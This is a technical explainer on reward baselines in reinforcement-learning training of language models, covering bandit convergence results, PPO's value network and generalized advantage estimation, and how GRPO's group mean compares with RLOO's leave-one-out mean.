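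Choosing such a baseline normally requires knowing the two highest rewards. But when an answer checker gives only 1 or 0, every baseline strictly between 0 and 1 has this property, including the mean of any group that contains both right and wrong answers. This particular problem can therefore only arise with graded rewards, such as those from a reward model.

The result also makes the mean reward look like a better baseline. Chung and colleagues expect the mean to exceed b* as training makes good actions more likely, which shrinks their scores. The mean would then err toward non-committal policies, even where it gives much higher variance than b*.

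### Sampling from a separate policy

Lock-in depends on the agent choosing its own data. Chung and colleagues also study an agent that samples from a separate behavior policy and corrects with importance ratios. They prove that the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, even with noisy rewards, provided the rewards are bounded and one arm is strictly best. The behavior policy must keep trying every arm. The smallest probability it gives any arm may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. Mixing the learner's policy with a uniform policy in fixed proportions meets this condition.

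No language model can sample this way, because there are too many possible responses to give each one a useful minimum probability. Sampling from an older copy of the model doesn't provide this protection either, since the older copy also gives most responses very little probability. Without exact importance ratios, the baseline also changes the expected gradient, which can cause a different and more severe loss of diversity.

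### How the mean reward limits aggressive updates

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) examines why the mean reward works well as a baseline with the natural gradient. In its bandits, the policy has one logit per arm, mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent samples one arm per update. Without a baseline, the agent can converge to a suboptimal policy when all rewards are positive and noise-free. With the policy's true expected reward as the baseline, the agent converges to the best arm with probability 1, and its expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

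Variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. Without the baseline, the mean squared size of the gradient estimate is the sum of r(a)²/π(a) over the arms. The baseline replaces r(a) with r(a) − V in this sum and adds terms that stay bounded. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. When the better arm's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the mean squared size rises from about 100 to 1,000 without the baseline and from about 26 to 250 with it. So convergence doesn't require bounded variance, though a fourfold reduction could still speed up learning.

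Mei and colleagues instead measure how aggressive an update is by how quickly π(a) would approach 1 if the agent happened to sample arm a at every step t. If 1 − π(a) shrinks faster than 1/t, for example as 1/t², the agent may never sample another arm. If it shrinks only as fast as 1/t, the agent eventually samples another arm, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

Without a baseline, arm a's logit rises by at least a fixed amount per sample, so 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially. If we subtract V, the advantage r(a) − V is at most 1 − π(a), so the steps get smaller as π(a) approaches 1. The logit then grows only logarithmically, and 1 − π(a) shrinks no faster than 1/t.

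In the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the second arm's advantage under this baseline is 0.7π₃ − 0.3π₁, where π₁ and π₃ are the probabilities of the best and worst arms. This advantage is positive when the arms start with equal probabilities, so the second arm can become the most likely at first. But because this happens slowly, the agent keeps sampling the other arms, which raises π₁ relative to π₃. Once π₃ is less than three-sevenths of π₁, the second arm's advantage is negative, and sampling it makes it less likely.

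The proofs rely on information that a real training run lacks. The theorem for noisy rewards requires the exact V. It also requires the sampled arm's true mean reward, because its step size is proportional to π(a)|r(a) − V|. The factor π(a) in the step size cancels the division by π(a) in the gradient estimate, so the parameter changes stay bounded even though the estimate doesn't. A second theorem, for problems with many states, allows a constant step size but assumes exact values for every action and a starting distribution that covers every state.

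Convergence can also take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the agent started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm. It took about eight million updates to move away from that arm, and this raised its reward from 0.95 to 0.97.

### From bandits to language models

Language models normally train with small steps and large batches, which bring the actual path closer to the expected path, which is the same for every baseline. Chung and colleagues found that the baseline had less effect at small step sizes. But a large batch can contain few responses to each prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used 8,192 responses per batch but only eight per prompt, so luck on a single prompt averages out much less than luck across the batch.

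Ordinary gradients also make permanent lock-in less likely. In the two-answer model with b = −1, sampling B changes the parameter by only αp, which shrinks as A's probability p falls. Over a long run of t B's, p therefore falls roughly as 1/(αt), which is slow enough for A to be sampled eventually. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient updates converge to the better of two arms with any bounded baseline, if the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. In their experiments, though, a negative baseline could keep the policy near the worse arm for a long time.

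They also tested both kinds of gradient in a grid of four rooms, where the agent had to pass nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. They tracked *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With the natural gradient, lower baselines made entropy fall faster, and the lowest left the agent unable to reach any goal. With the ordinary gradient, equal shifts above and below b* made little difference. After they scaled the shifts to the size of the advantages, the higher baselines preserved more entropy but gave lower returns.

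Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so a noisier baseline leads to smaller steps. If all gradients shrink together, Adam largely reverses the shrinkage, which weakens the protection that ordinary gradients provide. The convergence theorems above don't cover Adam.

A language model can also lose diversity without losing any reward. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, X and Y, and the model gives each half the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so the expected gradient is zero with any baseline. With the group mean as the baseline, every advantage is also zero and the model doesn't change. With a baseline of 0, each sample pushes the model toward the answer it gave, so the split changes at random and may become very uneven.

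### Entropy under different baselines

Zhu and colleagues trained models on only their correct responses or only their incorrect ones. With rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, this is equivalent to using baselines of 0 and 1, respectively, so both runs have the same expected on-policy gradient. A third method weights correct responses by 0.1 and incorrect ones by −1, which is equivalent, up to scale, to a baseline of about 0.91.

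The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the MATH dataset. Pass@k is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, so at large k, more diverse attempts tend to raise it.

| Training | Baseline | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
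| Weighted | 0.91 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Incorrect only | 1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | group mean | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Entropy fell rapidly when training used only correct responses and stayed near its original level when it used only incorrect ones. GRPO fell in between. This is the order expected from committal behavior. The MATH results are stronger evidence for a loss of diversity than the AIME 2025 results, because the ten-point gap on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems.

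Other researchers found the same entropy pattern. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports it for reasoning tasks, and *EAPO* (2026) reports it for open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B. Both papers also report that training on negative samples alone made responses longer.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the baseline more directly by replacing the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards, set by a number K between 0 and 1 (K = 0.5 gives the median). When rewards are either 0 or 1, the baseline is 0 if the share of correct responses is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise. At K = 0.2, the model therefore learns only from correct responses on most prompts, while at K = 0.8 it learns mostly from incorrect ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, K = 0.2 gave low entropy and limited gains in accuracy, while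 K = 0.8 gave high entropy, longer responses and unstable training.

It is less clear that sampling luck causes these differences, because the runs weren't purely on-policy. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four updates, so the last three used responses from a slightly older policy. Their loss also averages over the tokens in each response, so even a constant baseline can bias the gradient. Clipping is another possible cause. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping changes entropy even when rewards are random. The baseline helps determine which clipping bound applies. When Wu and colleagues tightened the upper bound, the most useful part of their method changed from ignoring failures on hard prompts to ignoring successes on easy ones.

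Some papers claim that the baseline affects entropy even through the expected gradient. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that a higher baseline always raises entropy more in a single step. But in their formula, a response's logit changes by π(y)(r(y) − b), which omits the other samples' effect on it. Including that effect gives π(y)(r(y) − V), which doesn't depend on b. *EntroPIC* (2025) states that training on positive samples lowers entropy and training on negative samples raises it. That can't hold in general for the expected on-policy gradient, because for a single prompt with rewards of 1 and 0, both kinds of sample push in the same direction on average. *EBPO* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a formula in which the change in entropy depends on the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't change that covariance, so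 the baseline drops out.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean better performance, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether there is a direct causal link. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, training on only one kind of sample harmed reasoning, even when entropy stayed high. Wu and colleagues got their best results at K = 0.4, which reduced entropy compared with the group-mean baseline. On AIME 2024, Pass@1 rose from 39.7 to 48.2, while Pass@16 rose only from 71.2 to 71.6.

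## What does PPO's value network do besides serve as a baseline?

At every token, PPO subtracts its value network's prediction of the eventual reward as a baseline. Depending on the parameter λ, it may also use the network's predictions at later tokens in place of the reward. In that case, errors in these predictions change the expected gradient as well as its variance.

### How the network learns

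Developers usually build the value network, or *critic*, by copying the policy or the reward model and giving it a new final layer that outputs a single number. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the network and its optimizer take up 112 GB of memory, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

Let V_t (often written V(s_t)) be the network's prediction from the prompt and the tokens before token t. When the only reward R comes at the end of the response, the network's squared-error loss compares every V_t with R, so every prefix of a response has the same target. The ideal predictions still differ between prefixes, because the squared error is smallest when V_t equals the average reward of all responses that begin with that prefix. But training rarely produces two responses with the same long prefix, so the network has to estimate these averages from single outcomes.

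### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO turns the predictions into advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). It starts from the change in predicted reward at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here r_t is the reward given at token t, which is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. GAE then adds up the current and later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token:

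$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

(The general formula also has a discount factor γ, which language-model training normally sets to 1.)

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V_t. The value network is then only a baseline, so errors in its predictions affect the variance of the on-policy gradient but not its expected value. This holds only if the network makes its predictions before it trains on the response's own reward. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, trains the value network first in each step but computes advantages from predictions made before that update.

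At λ = 0, the advantage is just δ_t, so for every token but the last it is V_{t+1} − V_t. The reward doesn't appear at all, and the next prediction replaces it. Using a prediction in place of an outcome in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Intermediate values of λ mix the two. For a response of T tokens,

$$A_t = \Big[(1-\lambda)\big(V_{t+1} + \lambda V_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t-1}V_T\big) + \lambda^{T-t}R\Big] - V_t$$

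PPO subtracts the value network's prediction V_t as a baseline, but it also uses the network's predictions at later tokens as rewards. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the actual reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage estimate for a token with 100 tokens after it.

### A three-token example

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and the network's predictions before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

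| Token | Prediction before it | Change δ | Advantage at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.95 | At λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.45 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.79 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The response is the same in every column, but training raises the first token's probability at λ = 1 and lowers it at λ = 0. The direction changes at a λ of about 0.44.

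If the predictions are accurate, the two settings agree on average. Of the responses that start with this first token, 20% earn 1 and give the token an advantage of +0.5, while 80% earn 0 and give it −0.5. The average is −0.3, which λ = 0 gives from a single response. Bootstrapping is useful because it removes the noise from the rest of the response.

But suppose the network's estimate of 0.2 for the second prefix is wrong, and the true value is 0.6. At λ = 1, the error raises the second token's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8. It would raise the advantage of any other token in that position by the same amount, so it averages out over many samples. At λ = 0, the error also lowers the first token's advantage from +0.1 to −0.3. This happens only when the model chooses that particular first token, so the error doesn't average out. Training then makes the model less likely to choose a token that improves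 its chances, and collecting more samples doesn't fix this.

### When bootstrapping goes wrong

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this kind in training for long mathematical reasoning. They initialized the value network from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and gave lower scores to earlier prefixes, so the value network's predictions tended to rise as a response went on. With λ = 0.95, early tokens received advantages that were too high, and responses became much shorter. A likely reason is that any token that brought the response closer to its end raised the predicted reward, whether or not it helped the model find the answer.

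One variant of PPO trains the value network on responses from a fixed policy before training the policy. It also uses λ = 1 for the network's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With λ below 1, the targets include the network's own predictions, and very little of the final reward reaches early tokens.

With Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME. Pretraining the value network raised the score to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. (The 29.4% run has the same scores on AIME and a second benchmark as a run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the value network. They may be the same run, in which case pretraining wasn't the only difference from ordinary PPO.) *VAPO* (2025), a later PPO recipe for reasoning, adopts both changes.

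Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. Their derivation correctly drops the subtracted V_t, but the expression still contains the later value predictions. The claim is true at λ = 1, or when those predictions are accurate.

Experiments have found different best values of λ for the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on human-preference rewards with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each reduction. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched between 0.95 and 1 for math problems and chose 1. With a pretrained value network, however, Yuan and colleagues got their worst AIME score at λ = 1. The scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1.

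Response length explains some of the disagreement, because the same λ gives the reward much less weight at the early tokens of a longer response. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) used λ = 0.999888, chosen so that the reward would still have a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On a set of reasoning puzzles, this scored clearly higher than λ = 1, though with only two runs per setting. The value network's accuracy probably matters too, since bootstrapping relies on its predictions.

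### How accurate value networks are

The usual measure of a value network is *explained variance*:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. At λ = 1, R − V is the advantage, so explained variance is the fraction by which the network reduces the variance of the advantages.

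A badly trained value network can do far worse than no network. *T1* reports that, in one set of runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the network's learning rate was 10 times the policy's and +0.11 when it was 20 times. *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether the network helps or hurts. Its method uses the network when explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise.

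A value network with high explained variance can still be poor at comparing steps within a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained networks whose explained variance reached 0.7 to 0.9, then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. To estimate each step's true value, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times from that step and averaged the rewards, a method known as *Monte Carlo* estimation. For most of training, the networks did little better than chance at giving their highest prediction to the best step.

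*TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested how often the value network correctly identified whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a response. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one example, the policy made a false claim that cut its chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the network's prediction rose slightly.

These results are compatible because a network can explain much of the variation in rewards just by recognizing which prompts are hard and which responses are going badly overall. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that PPO's network got better at separating successful responses from failures during training, while its predictions varied less within each response. They attribute this partly to the shared target. For one response with average prediction V̄, the loss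 splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar V)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation between the predictions. With unlimited data, the loss is still smallest at the true values, however much they vary, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. It matters when the network sees too few outcomes to learn where the true values change. These changes are even harder to learn between neighboring prefixes, which are nearly identical and produce similar gradients.

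### Experiments with better values

Venkatraman and colleagues ran the cleanest test by giving the value network information that the policy couldn't see. A correct answer is a legitimate input to a baseline because it doesn't depend on which tokens the policy samples. The value networks with and without this information had the same training settings and computing resources, and all the main runs used λ = 1 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

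They ran four comparisons. Two used the reasoning puzzles, one with a single response per prompt and the other with eight, and in both the network received the correct answer. In a task that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, it received the other three responses to the prompt and their rewards. In Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, it received the completed grid. The better-informed network led to higher rewards in all four comparisons. Rewards and explained variance both rose most in Sudoku and least in the puzzles with eight responses. These are averages of only two or three runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if lower variance caused the improvement.

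Li, Yan and colleagues instead changed which tokens the value network trained on. Their method, SP3O, applies the value network's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. The policy's loss stayed the same, with λ = 1. The value network's prediction error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The average score on seven math benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.5 to 50.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO scored 39.3 with the 4B model and 47.9 with the 8B model.

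The reason for this improvement is less certain. When Li, Yan and colleagues chose the three points at random, the 4B model scored 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Training on fewer tokens, which also limits the penalty on variation to three predictions, therefore doesn't produce the improvement by itself. The spacing of the points and coverage of the end of the response evidently matter. Without the extra point near the end, the model scored 44.1 and repeated itself much more.

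Wang and colleagues restructured the value network so that it outputs an adjustment at each token and converts the running total into a probability of success. This raised the average math score over PPO by 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. With the policy frozen, however, the new network predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network with the same loss. This improvement seems too small to explain the whole gain, so the new structure may also have improved the predictions in other ways.

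*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* offers a test without predictions for individual tokens. POISE, its method of reading a baseline from the policy's activations, assigns one number to the whole response. The paper varied the inputs to this estimate on Qwen3-4B while keeping two responses per prompt:

| Inputs to the estimate | Correlation with measured success rates | Average over seven math benchmarks |
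|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the generated tokens | 0.780 | 46.3 |
| Activations during reasoning | 0.821 | 48.7 |
| Both, plus activations on the prompt | 0.834 | 50.1 |

Better estimates were associated with better policies, although the correlations come from a separate test on held-out prompts and don't measure accuracy during these training runs.

Pretraining the value network for longer doesn't always help. When Yuan and colleagues pretrained it for 50, 100 and 150 steps, AIME scores after 100 steps of policy training were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. They suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) freezes the network after pretraining, so it can't adapt as the policy changes. Outdated predictions would add only variance at λ = 1, but they would also add bias at lower λ.

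### Replacing the network with Monte Carlo values

Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the value network. At each reasoning step, their method, VinePPO, samples nine completions of the response from the current policy and uses their average reward as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, as in GAE at λ = 0. This bootstrapping adds no bias, because the average reward of fresh completions equals the true value in expectation, even with a single completion.

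VinePPO was more accurate than PPO on two datasets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, with both the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one. Each update took longer because VinePPO generates extra completions, but it still reached that accuracy in 3 times less training time with the smaller model and 1.5 times less with the larger one.

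PPO and VinePPO differed in both their value estimates and how they used them, since PPO ran at λ = 1 and VinePPO used one-step differences. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say it does. In a separate test with RhoMath that avoids this problem, accuracy on MATH rose as they increased the number of completions per step from 1 to 3 to 9. All three versions have the same expected advantages, so the improvement must come from less noise.

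### Baseline, token credit or bootstrapping?

At λ = 1, the credit assignment that papers often attribute to the value network is part of its role as a baseline. Advantages differ between tokens in the same response, but replacing every V_t with one number for the prompt would leave the expected on-policy gradient unchanged. Predicting a value for each token helps by removing noise from the gradient estimate. For example, if a response is certain to succeed after its second step, an accurate network gives every later token an advantage of zero. With a prompt-level baseline of 0.5, each of those tokens would get +0.5, even though none of them affected the outcome.

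Apart from small effects of asynchronous training, the gains in *LE CRITIQUE* therefore come from a better baseline. The same argument applies to SP3O, and neither result requires bootstrapping.

Standard value networks seem to capture little of the possible benefit from token-level predictions. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* compared POISE with PPO at λ = 1. PPO scored 49.3 on the math benchmarks, 0.8 points below POISE. On the wider set of 17, it was 0.9 points behind with Qwen3-4B and 0.6 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. These differences are small, and PPO used one response per prompt where POISE used two, but predicting a value for every token gave PPO no visible advantage over one good estimate per response.

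Venkatraman and colleagues found something similar with their ordinary value network. It did better than a group mean on the reasoning puzzles, slightly worse on the program task and worse on Sudoku. They then tried a weighted average of the network's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses. They started with all the weight on the mean and adjusted it to predict rewards as well as possible. This beat the network alone on all four tasks in that experiment. Sudoku ended with the most weight on the network, although the network alone had done worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that poor predictions early in training had held the policy back.

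The results for λ slightly below 1 suggest that bootstrapping can add a further gain. But bootstrapping relies on differences between the value network's predictions, so it needs those predictions to be more accurate. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses such differences to assign credit to segments of a response in models that learn to use tools. Its method overtook PPO around when the value network's explained variance passed 0.60, after roughly 100 updates with a 7-billion-parameter model and 150 with a 3-billion-parameter one, whose value network learned more slowly.

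## How do GRPO's group mean and RLOO's leave-one-out mean differ?

GRPO and RLOO both sample G responses to a prompt and build the baseline from their rewards. GRPO subtracts R̄, the mean of all G rewards. RLOO subtracts b_i, the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, so each response has its own baseline. When every group has the same size, the two subtractions give advantages that differ only by a constant factor. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is a more important difference.

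### The same advantage at a different scale

The rewards in a group add up to R_i + (G − 1)b_i. Dividing by G gives the group mean, and subtracting that from R_i gives

$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) give this proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 for the first response and −0.25 for the others. Under RLOO, the first response's baseline is 0 and the others' is 1/3, so the advantages are 1 and −1/3. Multiplying these by 3/4 gives the group-mean advantages.

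Subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the advantage that RLOO gives, where G is the group size. RLOO's on-policy gradient is unbiased, so the group mean's expected gradient is (G − 1)/G times the true one. Papers often call the group mean biased because it includes the reward it is subtracted from, but this bias only shrinks the expected gradient, by 25% in groups of 4 and less than 2% in groups of 64, without changing its direction. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference, and Adam largely removes it anyway. PPO-style clipping isn't affected, because it depends only on the importance ratio and the advantage's sign.

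Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite RLOO's gradient for one prompt as an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g = \operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\ \tfrac12\,(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

where s_i is the score of response i. Each pair pushes the model toward the better response and away from the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. No baseline appears in this formula, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged.

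*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind" at reasonable group sizes. This overstates the effect of the mean, since the identity shows that the two updates point the same way at any group size. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) found RLOO more stable than GRPO, with better results. The choice of mean can't explain this, so the cause must be GRPO's division by the standard deviation or something else in the setup.

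The two baselines stop being equivalent when group sizes vary. If timeouts leave one prompt with 2 responses and another with 16, the group mean shrinks the first prompt's update by half and the second's by a sixteenth, relative to RLOO, so the first prompt has less influence compared with the second. The scaling also matters when the loss contains a term that it doesn't affect, such as a separate KL penalty. In groups of 2, switching from RLOO to the group mean changes the balance between reward and penalty as much as doubling the penalty's coefficient would.

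### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by s, the group's standard deviation, cancels the factor of (G − 1)/G because that factor also multiplies the standard deviation of the advantages. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing RLOO's advantages gives exactly GRPO's. The two means are therefore interchangeable with this division, even when group sizes vary.

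When k of the G responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation has a closed form:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Let Δ be the average score of the right responses minus the average score of the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick show that the prompt's update is sΔ with the division and s²Δ without it. For groups of eight:

| Right responses | Advantages without division (right, wrong) | Advantages with division (right, wrong) | Multiplier on Δ without division | Multiplier on Δ with division |
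|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evenly split groups don't always count most, because the size of the update depends on Δ as well as s. Bay and Yearick describe s as the size of the update, which holds in their one-parameter model, where Δ always equals 1. To see how Δ varies in general, let p be the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. The scores of right responses average ∇p/p, and those of wrong responses average −∇p/(1 − p), so the expected value of Δ is ∇p/(p(1 − p)), which is large when right or wrong answers are rare.

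Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore changes the length of each prompt's expected on-policy update but not its direction, which is along ∇p. Without the division, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times ∇p for every prompt, so training maximizes average accuracy. With it, the multiplier on ∇p approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)) as G grows. This is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p.

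In the large-group limit, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a multiplier of 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt at 50%. The difference is smaller in finite groups. For groups of eight responses (G = 8), a formula derived in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) gives multipliers of about 2.5 and 1.9. However rare success is, the multiplier can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for G = 8.

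*ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, calls GRPO's estimate biased because s depends on every response in the group, including the one whose advantage it scales. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *REINFORCE++*. For right-or-wrong rewards, this bias only changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, dividing by s raises the easiest and hardest problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, stalled on them.

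With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much the responses differ. In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 both end up with advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In that paper's experiment, replacing the division with a fixed multiplier of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also omits the division, on the grounds that it amplifies noise in groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

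Other comparisons found smaller or less consistent effects. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that not dividing by the standard deviation made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated, but made little difference when they were spread out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. The batch version was only marginally better, but the paper adopted it. Hu and colleagues also tried subtracting the group mean and then dividing by the batch's standard deviation. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could use Python to solve math problems, this scored 24.1 on average, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. Their version also used a different KL penalty, so the division may not account for the whole difference.

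### When every response gets the same reward

If all G responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero under both means, and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. (GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation s to avoid dividing by zero.) If each response is independently right with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 66% at p = 0.05.

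Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that they would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. In a training run reported in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), they made up 69% of all groups (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right). Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, found that their share rose from about 60% to over 80% during training.

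DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal and generates more until every group in the batch has mixed rewards. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that this filtering multiplies the expected update by a constant that is the same for all prompts, so the objective stays the same. The discarded groups would have contributed zero to the update, so removing them only reduces the number of groups in the average.

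Dynamic sampling makes updates less noisy but requires many more responses. Okonkwo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models for 300 updates with eight responses per prompt and tested them on six math benchmarks. Dynamic sampling raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.8 to 36.5, using 2.9 times as many responses, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 44.1 to 45.7, using 2.4 times as many.

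This neutrality depends on replacing a discarded group with one for a newly drawn prompt. Xu and Ding instead describe dynamic sampling as generating more responses to the same prompt until it has at least one success and one failure, which takes about 10 responses on average at p = 0.1. Resampling the same prompt would also change the objective, because hard prompts would no longer contribute zeros. If a trainer redrew whole groups of eight until one was mixed, a prompt at p = 0.05 would count three times as much as before, while a prompt at p = 0.5 would count about the same.

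### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that discarding equal-reward groups introduces a bias. They compare the advantage R_i − R̄ with the ideal R_i − p over only the groups with mixed rewards. On average, the estimated advantage is too low on hard prompts (p below 1/2) and too high on easy ones (p above 1/2). They conclude that training gives too little weight to right answers on hard prompts and penalizes wrong answers on easy prompts too lightly.

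Take a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight. The 43% of groups that are all wrong drop out, and the mean reward in the remaining groups is 0.176 instead of 0.1. The average advantage is therefore too low by 0.076, as their theorem predicts. The error looks different when right and wrong responses are separated:

| Response | Ideal advantage | Group mean, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out mean, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out mean, all groups |
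|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.9 | +0.788 | +0.900 | +0.9 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.192 | −0.1 |

Discarding all-wrong groups has no effect on right answers, because a group that contains a right answer can't be all wrong. The factor of 7/8 lowers the advantage of right answers from 0.9 to 0.788, and it applies equally to easy and hard prompts. The leave-one-out mean removes this reduction.

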